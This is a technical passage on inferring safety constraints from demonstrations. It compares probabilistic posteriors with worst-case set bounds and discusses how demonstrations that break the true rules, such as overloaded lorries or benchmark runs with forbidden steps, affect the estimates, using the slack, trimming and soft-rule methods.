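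Subramanian and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots and two driving tasks based on recordings of German motorways. At 70% confidence, the share of paths that broke the true limit fell below 30% for every simulated robot except the pendulum, on which every method did badly. On a walking robot, raising the confidence level from 30% to 50%, 70% and then 90% reduced both violations and reward. At 80% confidence, violations fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations.

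However, 70% confidence means that the inferred constraint should be at least as strict as the true one in 70% of cases. This is different from a violation rate below 30%, because in the other 30% of cases the policy might break the true limit on every trip or on very few. Testing this would require comparing the inferred constraint with the true one over many repetitions. The paper also states that the method assumes infallible experts and can't guarantee that a policy will never violate the true constraint.

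### What calibration would require

A posterior is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 27% happen 27% of the time. In the bridge example, 27% of the bridges where ten loads peaked at 7 tonnes should have a limit of 8 tonnes or more. If half of all bridges are rated at 10 tonnes, the true share is 47% and the flat prior is badly calibrated.

The most direct evidence on calibration in inverse optimization comes from a related problem, in which the feasible set is known and the objective is not. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, model noisy decisions in two ways. In the first, people find the best option, but something such as a measurement error then disturbs the decision. In the second, they solve the problem correctly but with a slightly wrong objective. The first model can produce decisions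 outside the feasible set, while the second, under a linear objective, puts every decision on the set's boundary. For each model, a sampling algorithm estimates a posterior and a credible region, which is a set of parameter values holding a chosen share of the posterior probability.

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, the credible regions contained the true objective about as often as their stated level implied, and shrank as the number of decisions grew. Chan and colleagues also prove that the posterior concentrates around the truth under standard conditions, including identifiability, which means that different parameter values produce different data.

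That condition often fails for constraints. Observing lorries that carry 7 tonnes cannot distinguish a limit of 8 tonnes from a limit of 10, and shortest paths around a large obstacle don't show what is in the middle of it. However much data the researcher collects, the posterior keeps the prior's relative probabilities for possibilities that the data can't distinguish. Good calibration for objectives is therefore little reason to expect good calibration for constraints. Simulations that generate noise from the assumed model also don't test whether real people are noisy in that way.

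### Worst-case bounds or probabilities

Chou and colleagues had previously built a planner that stays inside the guaranteed safe set, but they now argue that such planning is impossible in most realistic settings. A robot arm in a cluttered home would need demonstrations that touch every shelf and cupboard before it could certify a path. Even a certified path may be very inefficient. In the maze, it took about five times as much control effort. The bounds also treat all undetermined points alike, so the dispatcher has no reason to prefer 7.1 tonnes to 9.9 for the bridge, although almost any reasonable prior would provide one.

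A defender of the bounds can reply that this is the correct description of the evidence. Preferring 7.1 tonnes to 9.9 needs no probabilities, because any limit that allows 9.9 also allows 7.1. Choosing between, for example, passing to the left or the right of an obstacle does need a prior, and a wrong prior can be dangerous. Suppose 90% of the district's bridges are rated at 10 tonnes, the rest have limits spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the lorries can carry only 7. After a full lorry crosses, the posterior probability that 8 tonnes is safe is 99%, but it was already 92% before any lorry crossed, so most of that confidence comes from the prior. If this bridge happens to have a limit of 7.5, a dispatcher with a 5% risk threshold will send 8 tonnes across and overload it.

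Bayesians reply that a planner must decide how to treat the undetermined region whether or not it uses probabilities. The quadrotor averaged nine violations per flight when it avoided only what was certainly forbidden, and it could not have taken off if it had avoided everything undetermined. An explicit prior at least lets other people inspect the assumption and change it.

Part of this disagreement is about the model of behaviour, not the prior. If loads are spread evenly up to the limit, there is a 5% chance that the heaviest of ten loads is less than 74% of the limit. The heaviest observed load is 7 tonnes, so with 95% confidence the limit is at most 7/0.74, or about 9.4 tonnes, without any prior. This bound narrows the outer estimate, but it is wrong if the lorries are too small to carry loads near the limit.

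False assumptions can damage both methods. When the set method assumed one box but there were two pillars, it wrongly certified the second pillar as safe. A posterior restricted to one-box obstacles would also give that pillar zero probability. The bounds have the advantage of making a contradiction visible, because the estimates become empty when no candidate fits. An empty estimate showed that the arm needed a second box. A posterior that allows for noise never becomes empty. It can tolerate a few bad records, but it may also put high probability on the least bad of several wrong candidates, so the researcher has to check separately whether the model predicts the data well.

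### When a credible region gives back the bounds

The two methods agree when the prior gives some probability to every candidate in the assumed family, and the likelihood is positive for candidates that fit the record and zero for the rest. The candidates that keep some probability are then exactly the consistent sets. Except for points on a boundary, an option allowed with probability 1 is in the inner approximation, and one allowed with any probability above 0 is in the outer approximation.

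On the bridge, with the flat prior and evenly spread loads, the 95% credible region, made up of the most probable limits, runs from 7 to 9.17 tonnes. The 99% region ends at 9.77 and the 99.9% region at 9.97. As the percentage rises, the region approaches the full range from 7 to 10 that the set bounds gave. Every prior in the bridge table would lead to the same range, since the prior and the model of behaviour affect only how the probability is divided inside it. If hauliers occasionally break the limit, however, limits below 7 also keep some probability, and the full credible region becomes 0 to 10.

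Below 100%, the region also depends on which candidates the researcher leaves out. Dropping the least likely 5% removes the high limits, so the outer estimate shrinks to 9.17 tonnes and the inner one stays at 7. Dropping the lowest limits instead raises the inner estimate to 7.04 and leaves the outer one at 10. Chou and colleagues' planner takes the second approach, because it drops the constraints that most obstruct its path. The two-step robot that accepts a 10% risk ignores the deepest boxes, even though they are as probable as the others.

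A planner can therefore use the bounds wherever they determine whether a plan is safe, and probabilities only where they don't. It can also repeat the calculation with several priors and models of behaviour. If a plan has at least a 95% probability of being safe under all of them, the choice among them matters little. If the results range from 0.005% to 67%, as they did for the 8-tonne load, another observation is more useful than a better calculation. The robot arm can get one by touching the shelf gently, but the dispatcher can't test the bridge that way and should find out who built it.

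## Demonstrations that break the true rules

The inner approximation is certain only if every recorded decision was feasible. If each decision independently has a 1% chance of being infeasible, the chance that 100 decisions are all feasible is 37%. For 1,000 decisions it is 0.004%, so collecting more data makes a violation in the record more likely.

A single violation can add many forbidden points to the hull of the observed decisions. Suppose lorries may carry up to 6 tonnes of sand and gravel in total, and the observer has seen the permitted loads (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5). Their hull is a triangle with an area of 8. If one haulier breaks the rule with (5, 5) and nobody notices, the hull becomes a square with an area of 16, and all of the added area is forbidden. A planner that maximises the total load within this hull would then choose (5, 5).

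If the feasible set is convex, a forbidden decision can never lie inside the hull of the permitted ones, so any violation makes the inner estimate larger than the permitted decisions alone would. Later permitted decisions can't correct this, because adding decisions never shrinks a hull. The violation also can't be detected from a record without rejections, because some convex set always contains every decision in it. Conflicting labels from an oncologist, by contrast, can be detected because they leave the version space empty.

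In the grid method that Chou and colleagues use for robots, a violation can also create false obstacles. If a demonstrator cuts through a forbidden cell, the program marks that cell safe. When another demonstrator goes around it, the program has to attribute the detour to some other cell on the shorter path, and may mark open floor as guaranteed unsafe.

### How a forbidden decision enters the record

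Suppose a bridge has a limit of 7.5 tonnes, and the record lists a crossing at 7.9. There are four likely causes:

- **Measurement error:** the lorry weighed 7.4 tonnes, and the weighbridge was wrong.
- **Execution slip:** the haulier meant to load 7.4 tonnes but loaded 7.9.
- **Wrong label:** the guard turned the lorry back, and a clerk listed it among those that crossed.
- **Soft rule:** the haulier knows the limit and sometimes exceeds it when a customer is in a hurry.

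How a researcher can handle a violation depends on its cause. A measurement error moves a permitted decision by an amount that the researcher can often bound. A slip is usually small, but the decision itself was forbidden. A wrong label can put a point anywhere. Someone who treats a rule as soft will tend to break it repeatedly and in the same direction, because they gain by moving that way.

### A benchmark with violations added on purpose

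Measuring the effect of violations requires knowing the true rule. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out that nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers obey, so they used artificial agents as demonstrators rather than recorded drivers. They imposed limits on simulated tasks, trained agents that knew those limits, and recorded the agents' behaviour. They normally discard every run that breaks the limit, so the standard demonstrations contain no violations.

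The benchmark has five simulated robots with limits on position, a motorway task and some small grid worlds. In the motorway task, the learner controls one car in each of 3,041 scenarios taken from recordings of German traffic. Liu and colleagues chose limits that an agent tends to break for extra reward if it is unaware of them.

Realistic limits were difficult to set for the motorway, so the benchmark uses a speed limit of 40 m/s and a minimum gap of 20 metres. At the average speed of about 30 m/s, the recommended two-second gap is 60 metres, but even an agent that knew this limit often left the road to keep the gap. With a speed limit of 35 m/s, the car was already speeding at the start of many scenarios.

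Liu and colleagues compared four methods:

- BC2L trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrators' steps from the learner's, and uses it as the constraint.
- GACL adds the logarithm of a similar score to the reward, so a step with a score near zero carries an enormous penalty.
- MECL is the neural-network method of Anwar and colleagues.
- VICRL, their own method, learns a distribution over constraints and requires the policy to satisfy all the constraints it samples.

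The table gives the percentage of test runs that broke the true limit after training on demonstrations without violations.

| Task and hidden limit | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, position at least −3 | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant, position at least −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Walker, position at least −3 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Pendulum, position at least −0.015 | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
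| Swimmer, position at most 0.5 | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Motorway, speed at most 40 m/s | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Motorway, gap at least 20 m | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

Violation rates remained high on several tasks even when the demonstrations were perfect. GACL had low violation rates on the motorway, but its car left the road far more often than the other methods' cars did. As a result, its average rewards there were −19.3 and −17.0, while the other methods' were between −0.9 and 4.6.

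To test the effect of violations, Liu and colleagues made the demonstrators take random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the recorded runs contained a forbidden step. They ran this test on the five robots but report none for the motorway. As the share rose, the learned policies broke the limit significantly more often and earned less reward. GACL and BC2L were especially vulnerable. MECL was the most robust, although its performance dropped significantly at 80%. Liu and colleagues do not comment on how VICRL compared. They conclude that designing a robust method remains a challenge.

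MECL is robust in the sense that it deteriorated least, but that doesn't make it the safest choice. Even with clean data, it broke the half-cheetah's limit in 40% of runs, while GACL and VICRL never did.

Part of the vulnerability comes from how these networks learn. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) notes that the loss in two earlier neural methods pushes every state the demonstrators visited towards "feasible", which would include any forbidden ones. Ideally, such training ends with the learner visiting each state, forbidden or not, as often as the demonstrators did. A policy that perfectly imitated a data set in which 80% of runs contain a violation would break the limit in 80% of its own runs, so some of the rise that Liu and colleagues measured may be successful imitation.

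The test also covers only one of the four causes. Random actions resemble execution slips, and they make the demonstrations less rewarding and less safe. Drivers who speed to save time benefit from breaking the rules, which could mislead a learner more because the forbidden behaviour looks like good driving.

Later studies have often continued to assume that demonstrations obey the true rules. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* follows the benchmark's procedure and keeps only the runs that obey the limit. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) and Zhang and colleagues (2026) also start from safe demonstrations. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues reports that the mix of expert, violating and merely inefficient runs in a fixed data set strongly affects the results, and lists robustness to that mix as an open problem.

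### Errors with a known bound

If the researcher knows how large a measurement error can be, part of the inner approximation's certainty survives. Each record then stands for a set Cᵢ of possible true decisions. Lindner and colleagues describe the guaranteed hull, which keeps only the points that lie inside the hull wherever in those sets the true decisions were:

Ŝ = ∩ conv(x₁, …, x_k), taken over every choice of x₁ in C₁, …, x_k in C_k

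If every record can be wrong by up to e tonnes in each quantity, a load belongs to the guaranteed hull exactly when the box of width 2e centered on it fits inside the recorded hull. For the recorded loads (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5), the guaranteed hull has area 8(1 − e)². An error of up to 0.1 tonnes reduces the area from 8 to about 6.5, and an error of up to 0.5 tonnes reduces it to 2. When e is 1, the guaranteed hull contains only the load (2, 2), and when e is larger, it is empty.

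The guaranteed hull can be empty even when errors are tiny. If the three loads were (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5), they would lie on a line, and no box fits inside a line. When hauliers always load exactly to the limit, the researcher therefore gets no certain region unless someone also records a lighter load.

If the true decisions were feasible and the error bound is right, every point in the guaranteed hull is feasible. If the sets Cᵢ are confidence sets, the guarantee holds with the corresponding probability. The researcher must get the error bound from outside the record, such as from the weighbridge's certificate. The method doesn't help when a true decision broke the rules. For example, with the overloaded lorry in the record and e = 0.1, the guaranteed hull is the square from 1.1 to 4.9, half of which is forbidden.

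Computation is also a problem when each record has many features. Lindner and colleagues describe efficient algorithms for two or three features, but beyond that the work can grow in proportion to k^⌊d/2⌋ for k records with d features each. For 200 drivers, k^⌊d/2⌋ is 40,000 with four features and 1.6 billion with nine.

### Averages estimated from a few trips

In CoCoRL, Lindner and colleagues' method, the researcher estimates each driver's average behaviour from recorded trips and treats it as a point. A driver whose true average obeys a limit may have an estimated average that exceeds it, so the hull of the estimates can extend beyond the safe set.

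Lindner and colleagues prove that, for k drivers and m hidden limits, with enough trips per driver, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no policy in the estimated hull exceeds any threshold by more than ε. A standard inequality for averages of independent samples shows that, with that probability, no driver's estimate overstates any constraint cost by more than ε. Every policy in the hull is a weighted average of those estimates, so its expected total can't exceed a threshold by more than ε.

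Their published condition on the number of trips is n > d·log(mk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)), where d is the number of features and γ the discount factor. However, the proof omits the squares in the inequality it relies on (McDiarmid's). With the squares restored, and with constraint costs between 0 and 1 per step, a sufficient number is

n > log(mk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

With 200 drivers, four limits, four features, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the published formula requires 775 trips per driver and the corrected one requires 1,937. Discounted totals cannot exceed 10 when γ = 0.9, so this tolerance is about 5% of steps, as large as the whole collision limit in the driving experiment. Reducing the tolerance to 0.5% of steps requires a hundred times as many trips, or about 194,000 per driver under the corrected formula.

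The remaining guarantee allows a small excess. A researcher who needs exact safety can build the guaranteed hull from confidence sets around the averages, but that hull may be empty, especially with only one trip per driver. Lindner and colleagues say the researcher then needs a further assumption, such as that every single trip was safe. The tolerance theorem requires independent trips by a driver whose habits don't change. It also requires an upper bound on the number of hidden limits, but a generous guess adds few trips because m appears only inside the logarithm. In the example, doubling m adds 7% to the number of trips.

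The theorem still assumes that each driver's true average is safe, and Lindner and colleagues leave unsafe demonstrations to future work.

### Leaving out a few records

When some records may be real violations, the region has to be allowed to exclude them. One way is to add a slack variable ξₖ ≥ 0 to each record, which measures how far outside the region it lies, and to charge for its use:

minimise (size of region) + C·Σξₖ subject to aᵢ·xᵏ ≥ bᵢ − ξₖ for every record k and constraint i

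In the bridge example, the size of the estimate is the weight limit. Lowering the limit by a tonne reduces the size term by 1 and adds C to the penalty for every load above the limit, so the solver keeps lowering it as long as fewer than 1/C loads are above it. With C = 0.3, the solver stops at the fourth-heaviest load and leaves the three heavier loads outside the estimate. With C above 1, it leaves none outside, and the result is the ordinary inner estimate.

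The form of the penalty matters as much as its size. Suppose a clerk misplaces a decimal point and enters 70 tonnes, while all the other loads are 7 tonnes or less. Under the penalty above, the size of this error doesn't affect the limit, because only the number of loads outside the limit matters. If the penalty is C·Σξₖ² instead, the solver sets the limit at 70 − 1/(2C), or 68.3 tonnes. Zhang and colleagues use a squared penalty of this kind for demonstrated steps that their network would forbid. They don't present it as protection against violations, and their other program, for constraints of known form, has no slack, so every demonstrated step must be allowed.

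Trimming removes records outright. If at most r of the recorded loads broke the bridge's limit, at least one of the r + 1 heaviest was permitted, so the lightest of those r + 1 is certainly permitted too. With several quantities, the extreme records lie in many directions and the researcher doesn't know which ones to remove. Removing (1, 1) instead of (5, 5) from the four sand and gravel loads would leave a triangle that is forbidden except along one edge. The safe approach is to keep only the points that survive every possible choice:

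Ŝᵣ = ∩ conv(all records except those in R), taken over every set R of r records

If no more than r records are violations and the feasible set is convex, every point in this region is feasible. For the four loads and r = 1, the region is the single point (3, 3). If each load were recorded twice, the region would be the full square, but the guarantee would not apply if (5, 5) were a violation, because two records would then be violations. Trimming can therefore fail when the same violation is recorded more than r times.

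It requires outside knowledge of r, which can come from an estimated violation rate if violations are independent. The table illustrates this for 100 decisions.

| Chance that a decision is a violation | Chance that all 100 are feasible | Records to trim for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1 |
| 1% | 37% | 3 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 9 |
| 10% | 0.003% | 15 |

With many quantities, this much trimming may leave the region empty. The centrepoint theorem in geometry implies that, for 100 days of 26 foods, the region is guaranteed to contain a point only if r is 3 or less.

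Slack with a linear penalty gives the same guarantee as trimming in the bridge example, where there is only one direction in which to exceed the limit. This does not hold in general, because the solver excludes the records that add the smallest penalty, and those may not be the violations. The order-m frontiers used for firms have the same weakness. The confidence bounds for discarded samples concern how many future decisions the region covers, so they hold whether or not the discarded records were violations.

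### Rules that hold on average

If people treat a rule as soft, a single breach may be no violation at all. The usual way to model a soft rule is to limit an expected total:

E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

Each step has a constraint cost c, and the rule sets a limit ε on the total. The survey by Liu and colleagues calls the rule hard if ε equals the smallest total that any trajectory can have, usually 0, and soft if ε is larger. It lists a 2023 method by Gaurav and colleagues for learning soft constraints from demonstrations. The benchmark paper suggests that experts may instead follow the rule only with a certain probability.

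CoCoRL's limits apply to average behavior, so a driver who sometimes speeds can still be a valid demonstrator. Its guarantee covers averages, not single trips, so it requires several decisions from each person.

The researcher also has to supply ε, because the same behaviour fits different rules. Suppose the bridge's rule allows at most 1% of loads to exceed some weight u, so ε is 1%, and that hauliers as a group obey it. With 98% confidence, no more than three of 100 recorded loads are above u, so the fourth-heaviest load is at or below u. If the rule allows 5%, the researcher has to use the tenth-heaviest load for 97% confidence. These are the same calculations as for trimming, with ε in place of the violation rate. A rule that allows 1% of loads to exceed u therefore leads to the same estimate as a strict limit of u that 1% of loads break by mistake, although a haulier who deliberately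 overloads once a year is within the rules only in the first case.

### A violation or a rare choice

To trim the right records, a researcher has to know which ones are violations, and can't tell this from the records alone. Suppose 99% of loads are spread evenly between 0 and 7 tonnes and 1% between 7 and 10. The limit might be 7 tonnes, with one load in a hundred breaking it, or it might be 10 tonnes, with few hauliers owning a lorry that can carry more than 7. Both explanations give every possible set of records the same probability, so a million more loads would not help the researcher choose between them.

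If the violation rate is unrestricted, every candidate limit is consistent with the observed loads, even a limit of zero, which would make every load a violation. An upper bound on the rate restores an inner estimate. If at most 1% of loads are violations, the limit must be at least 7, but whether loads between 7 and 10 are allowed remains undetermined.

Assumptions about behaviour can help. If many loads were exactly 7 tonnes, the researcher might conclude that hauliers were loading to a limit and that the 9-tonne load broke it. But the same peak would appear if the most common lorry held 7 tonnes, and then the 9-tonne load could be an ordinary crossing by a larger lorry.

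Trimming can also cause harm by removing a rare but permitted choice. Suppose the law allows drivers to cross a solid line to let an ambulance pass, and one driver in 200 does so. A researcher who discards the most unusual 1% of drives will probably remove these, and a car that plans inside the trimmed region will block the ambulance. Since there are few such records, the researcher can often investigate them individually. On a bridge with 100 recorded loads and an expected violation rate of 1%, that means asking three hauliers what they carried, what their lorries can hold and whether they had permission.
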